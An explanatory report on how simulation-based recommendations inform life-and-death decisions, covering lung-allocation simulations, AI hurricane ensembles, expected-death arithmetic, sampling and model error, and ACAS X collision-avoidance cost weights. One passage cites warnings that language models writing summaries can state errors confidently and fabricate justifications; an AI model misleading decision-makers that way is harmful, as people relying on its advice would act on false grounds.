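# How simulation-based AI recommendations inform life-and-death choices and who bears responsibility

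## What simulation-based recommendations are and where lives depend on them

A simulation-based recommendation is advice based on many computer-generated scenarios. An analyst or a program takes several possible actions, simulates each one under a range of assumed conditions, counts the results, and presents the best-scoring action, or a ranking of them all, to the person who has to choose. Governments, hospitals, airlines and armed forces use such advice when people will die under some of the options, and occasionally under all of them. The software is called a *decision-support system* if it only informs or recommends and does not carry out the decision itself.

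Much of this work involves no AI, but AI has made some simulations far faster and has begun to take over tasks that people used to do by hand.

### The basic terms

Most of the terms used here come from a case in American medicine. In 2021 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for distributing donated organs in the United States, was redesigning its rules for lungs. Its lung committee wanted a points system that would score every waiting patient each time a donor lung became available. The score would combine, among other things, the patient's likely survival without a transplant, likely survival after one, and distance from the donor hospital. The committee asked for simulations to help it decide how much each factor should count. *Continuous distribution simulations for lung transplant* (Wey, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reported the results.

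A *simulation* is a computer model of how events could unfold under stated assumptions. The lung program simulated offering donor lungs, under a given set of rules, to the patients who were on American waiting lists in 2018 and 2019, and tracked who got a transplant and who died waiting.

A *scenario* is one set of assumed conditions that a modeller feeds into a simulation. The committee had six new scenarios, plus the current rules. One of the six gave 10% of the points to the practicalities of distance and equal weight to survival before and after transplant. Each scenario here is also an option, because the rule itself varies between scenarios. In a storm simulation, the scenarios mostly cover things nobody chooses, such as the storm's path, and the options are separate.

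A *run* is one execution of the simulation and gives one possible outcome. Wey and colleagues ran each scenario ten times. The runs differ because some events in the model depend on chance, such as whether a hospital accepts the lung on offer. Under the current rules, deaths on the waiting list ranged from 419 to 449 across the runs.

An *ensemble* is a set of runs, or of models, that together show a range of outcomes. Those ten runs are a small ensemble, and weather forecasters use larger ones. According to KION, a Californian television station, Google DeepMind's hurricane model runs many times from slightly different atmospheric conditions, which shows how sensitive the forecast is to small differences at the start.

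A *recommendation* is an option, or a ranking of options, that a system proposes to the person who decides. The lung report comes close to making one. It reports the fewest deaths on the waiting list under the rules that gave the most weight to survival without a transplant and the least to distance, but it does not advise the committee to adopt those rules.

*Expected deaths* are the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. To take invented numbers, suppose an option carries a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 200 people do. Its expected deaths are

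0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 200 = 20,

even though there is no possible outcome in which twenty people die. If every run of a simulation counts as equally likely, the sum is just the average over the runs. For the current lung rules that average was 435 deaths on the waiting list, and for the six alternatives it lay between 231 and 280.

### Forecast, classification and recommendation

When people say that a computer "predicted" something, they may mean one of three outputs. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is. A classification is a claim about what an object is. A simulation-based recommendation is advice about what to do, based on many simulated outcomes.

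An airliner's collision-avoidance unit produces a forecast, a classification and a recommendation within seconds, so it is a useful example of how the three differ. FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, describes how the older of the two main systems forecasts another aircraft's path to the point where the two planes will be closest. The unit classifies the other aircraft as a "threat", then recommends an action to the pilots through a recorded voice that calls "Climb, climb".

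The Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), the British government's guidance on checking its own analysis, similarly divides models into descriptive ("what is?"), predictive ("what might be?") and prescriptive ("what should be done if?"). The "if" matters because a prescription holds only under the assumptions that went into it.

The distinction matters because forecasts, classifications and recommendations go wrong in different ways. Anyone can check a storm forecast by waiting to see what the storm does, and a classification by going to look at the object. A recommendation can fail even when every forecast behind it is right, for example if the planners left out the best option, modelled the flood but not the traffic, or counted only some of the deaths. It is also harder to check afterwards, because only one option gets tried. A good record at forecasting hurricanes is therefore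 evidence about only one part of an evacuation decision.

### Where AI enters

The phrase "the AI recommended it" can refer to any of four quite separate jobs.

An AI model can itself be the simulator, as in weather forecasting. A conventional weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and uses a supercomputer to solve physical equations that predict what comes next. An AI weather model starts from the same data but applies patterns learned from decades of past weather. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett, of the US National Hurricane Center, said that because AI models run so quickly, forecasters "may soon have thousands of possible forecast outcomes" for a storm. He also pointed out that the two kinds of model make different kinds of error, which is a good reason to keep both. He named as a drawback that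 forecasters need to understand why an AI model produced a given result, and research on that is still under way.

AI can also simulate people, with software agents standing in for an enemy staff in a war game or a household deciding whether to leave home. This looks like the least reliable of the four uses. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies security and technology, separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, and warns that we lack both accurate models and directly observed data for the latter. Data about combat is even scarcer. There are few wars for an AI general to learn from, compared with the decades of weather available to an AI weather model, and the next opponent may not resemble earlier ones.

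A third job is searching for options. The lung committee had to think up its six alternatives in advance. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* reports a new algorithm that cut the time to simulate one year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, without changing the underlying simulation model. This let the team simulate thousands of policies and use mathematical optimisation to choose among them. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* also uses machine learning to map the trade-off between fairness and efficiency. A search like this can find rules that no committee member would have thought of. It can also find rules that score well only because of some quirk in the model, and that risk grows with the number of options it tries.

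Finally, AI can write the summary. The lung report runs to 128 pages, and a busy reader may stop after the three-page summary near the front. If a language model writes that summary, what it includes and omits becomes part of the advice, and a bad summary makes even a sound simulation unreliable for that reader. CSET warns that language models can mislead users by stating incorrect information confidently, fabricating justifications, and making people more likely to accept a mistaken recommendation.

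### The people in the chain

People are involved at every stage, however much of the work AI does. An organisation commissions the model and, in doing so, sets the question and usually the options. A modeller builds it, and a supplier may own, sell and maintain it. An analyst runs it for the case at hand and briefs the person who decides, and someone then carries out the decision.

In the lung case, the OPTN committee asked for the simulations, analysts at the national transplant registry ran them, and the committee weighed the results. The surgeons who work under the new rules may have had no part in this process. Military projects can involve more companies. Defense One (2025) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, had hired Scale AI for Thunderforge, an American project to build AI tools for war planning. According to the report, Scale AI would work with Anduril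 and Microsoft on a product for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. A commander there would be relying on the work of three companies, under a contract that another office signed.

Ordinary chains of this sort often have no one who checks the analysis. The Government Analysis Function's guidance sets out four roles: a commissioner who asks for the analysis, an analyst who does it, an assurer who reviews it, and an approver who scrutinises the work of both the analyst and the assurer. One person may hold several roles when the job is quick or simple, but the analyst must never also be the assurer. A single person is accountable for each role, even where a committee does the work. A department that hires outsiders stays accountable for meeting the guidance's requirements. These rules cover the quality of analysis and don't settle who should answer for a death that follows from a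 decision, even when everyone has met them.

### Five uses, and how long a person has to object

**Aircraft collision avoidance** leaves the least time to decide. The newer system, ACAS Xa, combines a table that its designers computed in advance with calculations on board. The older system warns pilots to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and the newer system's thresholds are similar. Pilots must begin to respond within five seconds. They may refuse if obeying would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. The FAA holds that the system does not reduce the crew's responsibility, but concedes that a crew may not have time to find out whether a warning is false. Some autopilots can respond without the pilot, and the system is then no longer just decision support.

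**Epidemics** move more slowly. Modellers simulate how an infection would spread with and without measures such as closing schools, and ministers compare the projected deaths, as British ministers did with Imperial College London's projections in March 2020. Ministers can reject the advice and usually have days, sometimes weeks, to decide, but infections keep multiplying in the meantime.

**Storms and floods** fall in between. Officials decide whether to order an evacuation, and no forecast binds them. They may have a day or two to decide before a hurricane, but less than an hour before a flash flood. AI forecasting is advancing quickly. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (September 2026) reported that DeepMind's model had so far that year predicted storm tracks more accurately than the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, and that DeepMind's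 newest experimental ensemble had 64 members. Hogsett, looking back on 2025 in the National Weather Service interview, had maintained that the official forecast outperformed any single model over many storms. Neither claim is about evacuation orders, but the two are hard to reconcile, at least for storm tracks, because Local 10 has DeepMind's model ahead for a second season in a row.

**Organ allocation** involves decisions on two timescales. A committee choosing the rules has weeks or months and can reject whatever the simulations favour. Once the rules are in force, a computer ranks the patients for each organ. The organisation that recovers the organ must follow that ranking unless an approved exception applies, according to The Alliance, a body that advises such organisations. The patient's hospital can still decline the organ. OPTN (2017) gave the hospital of the first-ranked patient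 one hour to answer, and 30 minutes to a hospital whose patient moves up to first place later. OPTN (2023) still cited the one-hour limit and left the final decision with the transplant programme. Simulations help to shape the ranking beforehand, but none are run during that hour.

**Military planning** is the least settled of the five. The Thunderforge contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes AI agents that "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action" (candidate plans). beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, a repost from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, described the project as in its early stages after a partial trial in a tabletop exercise. A commander can reject the plan, with perhaps months to decide on a campaign plan or perhaps minutes when under attack.

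In all five cases, a person may reject the recommendation. How useful that option is depends on how much time the person has and whether they have anything besides the output to go on. A pilot who can see the other aircraft is better placed than a minister who has a week to decide but no second model.

The lung rules show what else such a person needs to know. The new system took effect in March 2023. A year later, *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, reported that the rate at which patients left the list because they had died or become too sick had fallen by 29%. The simulations had also shown fewer deaths on the list, but they had shown the transplant rate falling under every alternative, and it rose by 16%. This mismatch raises the question of whether the simulations' numbers can be trusted, though it does not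 prove the model wrong, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new rules from other changes in those years. The simulations also showed transplant rates rising for children and falling for patients of 65 and over, which raises the question of how to compare one group's deaths with another's. A third question is who is responsible for the choice if a patient who would have lived under the old rules dies waiting.

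## Defining the options and generating the scenarios

The 435 deaths in the lung simulations are deaths on the waiting list, so they exclude patients who died of complications after receiving a lung. Before a simulation can run, someone has to decide what to count and which options to compare, and these decisions can determine which option ranks first.

### An invented evacuation

A hypothetical hurricane, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on those answers. The storm is two days from a coastal county, whose officials can order everyone to evacuate now or wait. Analysts simulate the storm 10,000 times, and it hits the county in 2,000 runs (20%). For each simulated storm, the program calculates the deaths under both options.

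Evacuating now causes 12 deaths in every run, from road crashes and the strain of moving hospital patients. Another 40 people die if the storm hits, because some people stay behind. Waiting causes no deaths if the storm misses and 150 if it hits.

| Invented example | Storm misses (80%) | Storm hits (20%) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate now | 12 | 52 | 20 |
| Wait | 0 | 150 | 30 |

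Expected deaths are 12 + 0.2 × 40 = 20 for evacuating and 0.2 × 150 = 30 for waiting, so evacuating saves ten lives on average. But evacuating is the worse choice in the 80% of runs where the storm misses, because 12 people die in the evacuation and it saves no one.

### What to settle before the first run

The county compared two options because its analysts started with two. Suppose a planner suggests moving only the people who live in the flood zone, and under this plan 5people die in every run and 55 more die if the storm hits. The expected deaths are 5 + 0.2 × 55 = 16, fewer than under either original option. The analysts could not have told from the first set of results that a better plan was missing. An automated search, like the one for kidney rules, can consider more plans, but only those that someone has described to the program in a form it can vary.

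"Waiting" needs a more precise definition. The 150 deaths assume that no order ever comes, but officials who hold off on Monday can still order people out on Tuesday. If the forecast is certain by then, and a hurried evacuation would reduce total deaths in a direct hit to 90, waiting leads to 0.2 × 90 = 18 expected deaths, fewer than evacuating now. People also act without orders. Some households leave as soon as they see the forecast, and in an epidemic some people stay at home before any lockdown. A "do nothing" scenario in which everyone carries on as usual therefore overstates the deaths from inaction and makes every alternative look better than it is. The lung committee's baseline was easier to define because it was the set of rules already in force.

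The recommendation also depends on whose deaths the simulation counts. Suppose 70 of the 150 people who die if the county waits are holidaymakers, all of whom would get out safely under an evacuation order. A simulation based on the county's list of residents leaves them out. Waiting then scores 0.2 × 80 = 16 against 20 for evacuating, so the recommendation changes from evacuating to waiting, even though the storm and the roads are the same.

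The date when the count of deaths stops also matters. A count that ends when the wind drops misses frail people who die in the weeks after a move and people who die because the power is still off. Suppose three more months add 14 deaths to every run with an evacuation, and 15 to every run in which the county waits and the storm hits. The count for evacuating rises to 34 and the count for waiting rises to 33. With other numbers, the longer count could strengthen the case for evacuating.

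Officials ought to worry most about omitting the deaths that the response itself causes, although this omission seems the least worrying at first.

If the 12 deaths on the way out are left out, evacuating scores 8 expected deaths and waiting scores 30. Evacuating still ranks first when the storm has a 20% chance of hitting, so the omission is easy to overlook. But evacuating now ranks first for every storm, even one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting, because it appears to cause no deaths when the storm misses. With the 12 included, a storm with a 5% chance of hitting gives 14 expected deaths for evacuating and 7.5 for waiting.

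An analyst could defend several of these versions. The choice depends on what the decision is for, so the person who commissions the analysis should make that choice in writing. Otherwise the modeller has to guess, and the guess will look like a finding in the results.

### Ways of producing scenarios

*Monte Carlo sampling* works with almost any simulation. The analyst lists the uncertain inputs, such as the storm's speed, the tide at landfall and the share of households that will obey an order, and gives each a range of values with a probability for each value. The program draws one value for every input at random, simulates that scenario, records the deaths, and repeats the process with new draws. The share of runs in which the storm hits is an estimate of the probability of a hit.

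The program has to account for how variables are related when it draws their values. If a late order usually means heavier traffic, drawing the two separately will produce too few runs with both, and those may be the runs with the most deaths.

Running only the average scenario saves time but can give a badly wrong answer. In a hypothetical example, a sea wall holds back four metres of water, and the surge is two metres in half the runs and five in the other half. The average surge is 3.5 metres, so nobody dies in the average scenario, but the town floods in half the runs. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with wind. An earlier AI model whose forecasts resembled an average of possible weather gave wind speeds that were much too low, and the remedy was to compute the speed separately in each simulated forecast.

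Weather ensembles like DeepMind's also vary the starting conditions, because nobody can measure the whole atmosphere. *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes how the 50 forecasts in an AI ensemble get different starting conditions. Some differences reflect uncertainty in the estimate of today's weather, and forecasters choose others because they would grow fastest.

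That may not be enough for an AI model. Price and colleagues tried it with GraphCast, the earlier model, which always produces the same forecast from the same start. They had to add extra noise to the starting states to improve the ensemble, but the ensemble was still consistently overconfident, meaning that the actual weather fell near or beyond the edges of the simulated range too often.

An *agent-based model* adds what people do by simulating individuals who each follow rules. In the invented county, every household might check the forecast, decide whether to leave, pick a road and slow down when the road fills up. Thousands of these separate choices then produce traffic jams that nobody entered as an input. The 12, 40 and 150 deaths could come from such a model. They would then depend on how it represents behaviour, whether an analyst wrote the rules or a language model simulates the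 households' decisions.

### How an AI model turns today's weather into many storms

GenCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is a *generative* model. It produces whole sequences of possible weather, much as an image generator produces possible pictures, and chance enters at every step:

1. The model takes in two states of the world's weather, the current one and the one from 12 hours earlier. Each contains more than 80 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, for points a quarter of a degree apart across the globe.
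2. It starts with random noise and refines it repeatedly, guided by the two known states, until the noise has become a plausible change in the weather over the next 12 hours. Adding that change to the current state gives the next one.
3. The new state and the current one become the inputs for the next step. Thirty steps make a 15-day forecast.
4. Fresh noise gives a different 15-day forecast from the same start. GenCast's developers also varied the starting state.
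5. A separate tracking program looks for storm centres in each forecast and joins them into tracks. The share of forecasts with a centre in a given square at a given time is the estimated probability of the storm being there.

In symbols, with X₀ for the current state, X₋₁ for the one before it and X₁ to X₃₀ for the forecast, the probability of a whole sequence is

p(X₁, …, X₃₀ | X₀, X₋₁) = p(X₁ | X₀, X₋₁) × p(X₂ | X₁, X₀) × … × p(X₃₀ | X₂₉, X₂₈).

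Each factor is the probability of one state given the two before it. If the storm turns north on day three of a run, day four starts from there, so each run is a continuous sequence of events that an evacuation model can use. GenCast learned these probabilities from 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

The refining in step 2 takes about eight minutes for one 15-day forecast on one specialised chip. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, FGN, that does not need this refining. At each six-hour step, FGN draws only 32 random numbers, which alter the whole network, and computes the next state in a single pass. Because the same 32 numbers affect the whole globe, the weather in neighbouring places varies together. A 15-day forecast takes just under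 a minute.

FGN also represents uncertainty about the model itself. The developers trained four networks separately, from different random starting points, and each produces a quarter of the ensemble. The differences between the networks represent what the training data left unsettled, while the random numbers represent chance in the weather. One network produced some unstable forecasts during testing, so the team retrained it from a different starting point.

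These methods are already in daily use. According to ECMWF's *aifs ens 2.0*, the second version of its AI ensemble went into operation on 12 May 2026 and produces 51 forecasts four times a day. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports an increase from 50 to 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone, with a version of FGN also trained on records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Local 10's lower figure was for an experimental ensemble.

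Step 5 includes an unstated choice that affects the probability of a hit. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) started forecasts shortly before the first recorded winds of 53 storms in 2025. On average, the tracking program found the right storm in 79% of FGN's runs and 66% of runs from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. In the other runs, the storm may never have formed, or the program may have missed it.

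Suppose the tracker finds the invented hurricane in 7,900 of the 10,000 runs, and 2,000 of those hit the county. If the storm died out in the other 2,100, the chance of a hit is 20%. If the tracker lost it, and those storms hit the county at the same rate as the rest, the chance is about 25%.

### Disasters too rare to turn up

If an outcome has a 1% chance of occurring, about three in five ensembles of 50 runs will not include it, while an ensemble of 1,000 runs will include it about ten times. Google DeepMind gives this as the reason for its larger ensemble, which is meant to capture events such as the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa in 2025.

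For rarer disasters, even 10,000 runs may be too few. If the invented example also included a one-in-10,000 chance that waiting ends with a collapsed dam and 50,000 deaths, waiting would have five more expected deaths, half the gap between the two options. Yet about 37% of 10,000-run ensembles would contain no collapse, so their averages would leave out those five deaths. An ensemble with two collapses would add ten deaths to the average instead of five.

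Rare-event sampling concentrates computing time on the runs that are heading for extreme weather. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) describes the basic procedure. The program pauses the runs partway, drops some that are heading for mild weather, and copies some that are heading for an extreme. It changes each copy slightly so that the copies drift apart, and then repeats the process.

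The program also has to adjust the weight of each run, or the disaster would look far too likely. In a simple version, when a run splits in two, each copy gets half its weight, so after three splits a copy has one-eighth of the original weight. Expected deaths are then the sum of each run's deaths multiplied by its weight, rather than the plain average used for the lung simulations.

*AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses a fast AI model to help choose which simulation runs to copy. With an ensemble of only 400 runs, the method estimated the frequency of events as rare as once in 50,000 years, using several hundred times less computing than waiting for them to occur by chance. But the estimates describe weather in PlaSim, the climate model that produced the runs, and the paper does not establish how closely PlaSim's extremes match real ones.

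The method also needs time for the copies to drift apart. It has worked on extremes that develop over a season, which is long enough for many rounds of copying, but few rounds fit into the two days before a hurricane reaches the coast.

### Sampling error and model error

*Sampling error* comes from using a finite number of runs. It is easy to calculate for the invented evacuation without the dam. Subtracting the deaths under evacuation from the deaths under waiting gives 150 − 52 = 98 in each run where the storm hits and 0 − 12 = −12 in each run where it misses. The average over all runs is the gap of ten.

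The two results lie 110 apart, so their standard deviation, a measure of how far single runs stray from the average, is 110 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 44. Dividing by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in the gap:

44 / √100 = 4.4 deaths with 100 runs

44 / √10,000 = 0.44 deaths with 10,000 runs

Using a hundred times as many runs cuts the error to a tenth. With 50 runs, the size of many weather ensembles, about one ensemble in twenty would by chance contain so few hits that waiting looked better. With 100 runs, this would happen in fewer than one ensemble in a hundred, and with 10,000 it would almost never happen.

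The figures hold only if the program tests both options against the same storms. With a separate set of 100 storms for each option, the error would be 6.2 deaths instead of 4.4, because one option might by chance face more hits. Each option must also face a different storm in every run. If the county reached 10,000 runs by pairing each of 1,000 storms with ten simulated evacuations, the error would be about 1.4 deaths, because only 1,000 storms could hit or miss.

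*Model error* comes from the model being wrong about the world. Suppose the simulated storms all drift slightly too far west, and the real chance of a hit is 8%. Evacuating then leads to 12 + 0.08 × 40 = 15.2 expected deaths and waiting leads to 0.08 × 150 = 12, so the county should wait. The simulation will still show evacuation saving ten lives. A million runs would shrink the standard error of that difference to 0.044 lives, but the estimated chance of a hit would stay near 20%.

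Not every model error changes the recommendation. Price and colleagues cite a standard rule for such decisions, which is to prepare whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent. Here the cost is 12 lives and the preventable loss is 150 − 40 = 110 lives, so the threshold is 12/110, or about 10.9%. The county should still evacuate if the real chance is 15%, but not if it is 8%.

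Chalumeau and colleagues found this kind of lasting model error in real AI ensembles. FGN and GenCast predicted storm positions more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, but both tended to underestimate the strongest winds, at least in the earlier part of the forecast. A likely source is ERA5, the data both models were first trained on, which also underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Further training on more recent operational data did not remove the bias.

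More runs from such a model would produce more storms with weak winds. If the weak winds halved both the 40 deaths and the 150 in the invented example, evacuating would score 16 and waiting 15, and the county would wait when it should have evacuated.

Comparing models is more useful here than adding runs, provided the models are unlikely to make the same mistakes. FGN's four networks share a design and training data, so they can all be wrong in the same way. Agreement from another agency's AI model doesn't settle much either, because it may have learned from the same data. ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* shows that the first version of its AI ensemble learned from ERA5, as FGN did. NOAA (2025), the American weather and ocean agency, describes a more promising approach that combines 31 AI forecasts with 31 from a physics-based model. According to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*,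 the combination consistently outperforms either half alone.

Forecasters still have to decide how much to trust each model. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, Dan Brown of the US National Hurricane Center said individual models can "wildly flip" a storm's track or strength from one forecast cycle to the next, and that specialists use their judgement to choose and blend them. If one model gives the invented county a 20% chance of a hit and another gives 8%, its officials have a reason to doubt the recommendation. Neither model's standard error would have shown them this disagreement.

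## From simulation runs to a recommended option

In the invented hurricane example, simulating the same 10,000 storms under each of two options gives the county's analysts 20,000 death counts. To recommend an option, they have to reduce each option's counts to a score and compare the scores.

### Scoring and searching

The usual score is the average, which gives 20 expected deaths for evacuating and 30 for waiting. But if the program counts how often each option comes out ahead, waiting is better in 80% of the runs. If it compares only the worst run, evacuating is better, with 52 deaths against 150. For a score that also includes money or disruption, someone has to decide how much of either counts as much as one death.

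A program can easily test two options against every storm, but testing thousands of options may take too long, so a search runs some options more than others. It might run every option a few times, drop the worst and run the rest again. It might also use a *surrogate*, a quick approximation of the simulator fitted to the runs so far, to pick which option to try next. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers using surrogates to tune the system that warns airline pilots of a collision.

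Both methods search for the best option in one situation, which takes too long when a pilot has 20 seconds to act. The alternative is to work out the best action for every situation in advance and store the answers.

To calculate the 18 expected deaths from waiting on Monday, the analysts in the invented county first had to work out the best choice for Tuesday. Working backwards from the last decision is called *dynamic programming*. The designers of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X used it for millions of situations.

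### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The older system, TCAS, projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and applies a large set of hand-written rules that are hard to change. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that one update with only a few changes took nearly six years to develop and validate. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers that a computer calculates from a list of penalties and a model of how aircraft move.

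For advice to climb or descend, the model describes an encounter with five quantities: the difference in height between the aircraft, how fast each is climbing or descending, the time left until they are too close horizontally, and the last advisory the pilot received. Each combination of values is a *state*. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, put the number of states at up to 10 million. The computer fills in the table as follows:

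1. It starts at the moment of possible collision and gives a large cost to the states in which the aircraft collide.
2. It goes back one time step. For each state and each possible action, such as "climb", "descend" or no alert, the model gives the probability of every state that could come next. The other aircraft may change its climb or descent at random, and the pilot may respond late.
3. The cost of an action is any immediate cost, such as the cost of alerting the pilot, plus the average cost of the next states, weighted by their probabilities.
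4. The lowest of these costs becomes the cost of being in that state.
5. The computer repeats steps 2 to 4, one time step earlier each time, until the table is full.

In symbols, with s for the current state, a for the action and s′ for a possible next state,

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), where V(s) is the lowest C(s, a) over all the actions.

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability from the model, and the sum runs over all the next states. The calculation needs no simulation runs, because it covers every path through the states without listing them. Kochenderfer and colleagues' model had more possible paths than particles in the universe, yet a desktop computer filled the table in about 10 minutes. Engineers then use simulation runs to test the table.

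The system's sensors are imperfect, so it can never determine the exact state in flight. Every second it generates a set of possible states, each with a weight, uses those weights to average the stored penalties for each action, and selects the action with the lowest average. Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, gives an example in which not alerting has a penalty of 0.8 and levelling off has a penalty of 0.1, so the system advises the pilot to level off.

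Some of the resulting behaviour surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the table sometimes delays the alert. The delay makes sense because an early alert might send the pilot the wrong way, and a few seconds later it may be clear which aircraft will end up above the other.

In a simplified version of the model, the table produced another odd result: it gave no alerts during the last five seconds before a collision. That version assumed that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, so an alert that late could do no good. Real pilots sometimes respond faster, and once the designers allowed for that, the late alerts appeared. No one could have learned from the table alone that the first odd result was a good idea and the second came from a bad assumption.

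### The value judgement in the costs

The designers also have to decide how bad a needless alert is compared with a near-collision, which in these tests means two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Rosenkrans reports that Michael Castle, an engineer working for the FAA, gave example weights of 1 for a near-collision and 0.01 for an alert. These are not the weights in the approved design.

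Suppose the chance of a near-collision is 0.8% without an alert and 0.1% with one. With Castle's weights, the expected penalty is 0.008 for staying silent and 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 for alerting, so the system stays silent, even though an alert would remove seven-eighths of the risk. If the chances were 3% and 0.5%, the penalties would be 0.03 for staying silent and 0.015 for alerting, so the system would alert the pilot.

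In general, these weights justify an alert only if it cuts the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. The designers in effect accept up to 100 alerts to prevent one near-collision. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one near-collision in ten is an actual collision, so the limit is more than 1,000 alerts for each collision prevented. If the designers halved the weight on alerts, both limits would double. No calculation can show which limit is right, because that depends on how much disruption a given reduction in the risk of death is worth.

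There are good reasons to penalize alerts. Castle pointed out that a system that alerted pilots all the time would, in theory, be perfectly safe. In practice, pilots who hear too many false alarms may stop trusting the real ones. Simulations can miss this danger. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses a simulator in which pilots always obey, five seconds after the first advisory. False alarms can't make these simulated pilots less obedient, so the penalty for each alert has to stand in for the damage to trust.

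Katz and colleagues write that the balance should meet the needs of stakeholders such as the FAA, a European air-traffic research project, equipment vendors and pilot associations. Their examples do not include passengers, who bear most of the risk.

The choice of penalties had large effects during development. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of adjustment over 15 months. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite.

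If a second reversal carries an infinite penalty, the system will never make one, even if the model shows that it would prevent a collision. That may well be right, since a pilot who hears "climb", "descend" and "climb" again might do nothing useful. But reversals can also save lives. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that one would have prevented the 2002 collision over Überlingen. Anyone who reviews such a system should ask to see the penalties, especially the infinite ones.

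Other rules override the table. Both systems withhold climb and descend advisories close to the ground. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that the FAA's Neal Suchy told investigators that neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, would have advised the pilots to climb or descend. Both would have given only a traffic alert, a warning that another aircraft is near. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype helicopter version of ACAS X gave the helicopter's crew a traffic alert 73 seconds before the collision.

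### What the simulated encounters showed

To test the table, engineers use a much more detailed model of how aircraft meet. Researchers built the American model from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One part draws a starting position and speed for each aircraft, and another determines how these change from moment to moment. The model links related quantities, such as altitude and speed. Testers use it to generate millions of encounters and simulate each one twice, once with TCAS and once with ACAS X.

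The standard measure of safety is the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Holland and colleagues found a ratio of 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, so for every 10,000 near-collisions that would happen with no system, 360 would happen with TCAS and 148 with ACAS X.

The advice itself would cause about 81 of those 148 near-collisions. Holland and colleagues call these "induced" and count them separately from the ones the system failed to prevent. The equivalent number for TCAS was 162, so ACAS X was better here too. Still, the overall risk ratio doesn't show that some people in the simulation were in danger only because a pilot followed the advice.

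The published gains over TCAS vary a good deal:

| Published test | Simulated encounters | Reduction in near-collision risk | Reduction in alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | Several sets | 47% | 40% |
| Holland and colleagues, 2013 | Millions | 59% | 59% (50% in one passage) |
| Lee and colleagues, 2018 | 5.96 million | 20% | 52%, on a separate set |
| Same study, second set | 75.2 million | 17% | |
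| Same study, third set | 100,000 | 54% | |

ACAS X beat TCAS in every row, which is good evidence that it is safer in simulated encounters. The size of the gain is much less certain. Lee and colleagues report on a prototype from several years after Holland's, so design changes may explain part of the drop from 59% to 20%. But their three results for a single version range from 17% to 54%, and sampling error can't plausibly explain that gap with so many encounters. The choice of encounters matters, so anyone quoting "54% safer" should say which set it came from.

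The averages also obscure a weakness on approaches to parallel runways, where the 2012 version of ACAS X gave 38% more advisories than TCAS. Aircraft on these approaches fly close together on purpose, but the designers had not included the procedure in the model they used to compute the table. They later added a separate table for it.

Real flights exposed further problems. Katz and colleagues report that the developers flew 279 scripted encounters and then tested ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, and that both led to changes. European rules have allowed the system as an alternative to TCAS since March 2025, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*. In the United States, an undated FAA presentation listed no certifications granted or applied for under its current standard. The figures in the table come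 from simulations, and years of airline service could still produce different ones.

### The Air Force trials and Thunderforge

ACAS X chooses from a short list of actions, and its designers can specify the penalty for each one. Military planners have to come up with the options first. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials called DASH, in which AI tools and military staff wrote courses of action for the same problems.

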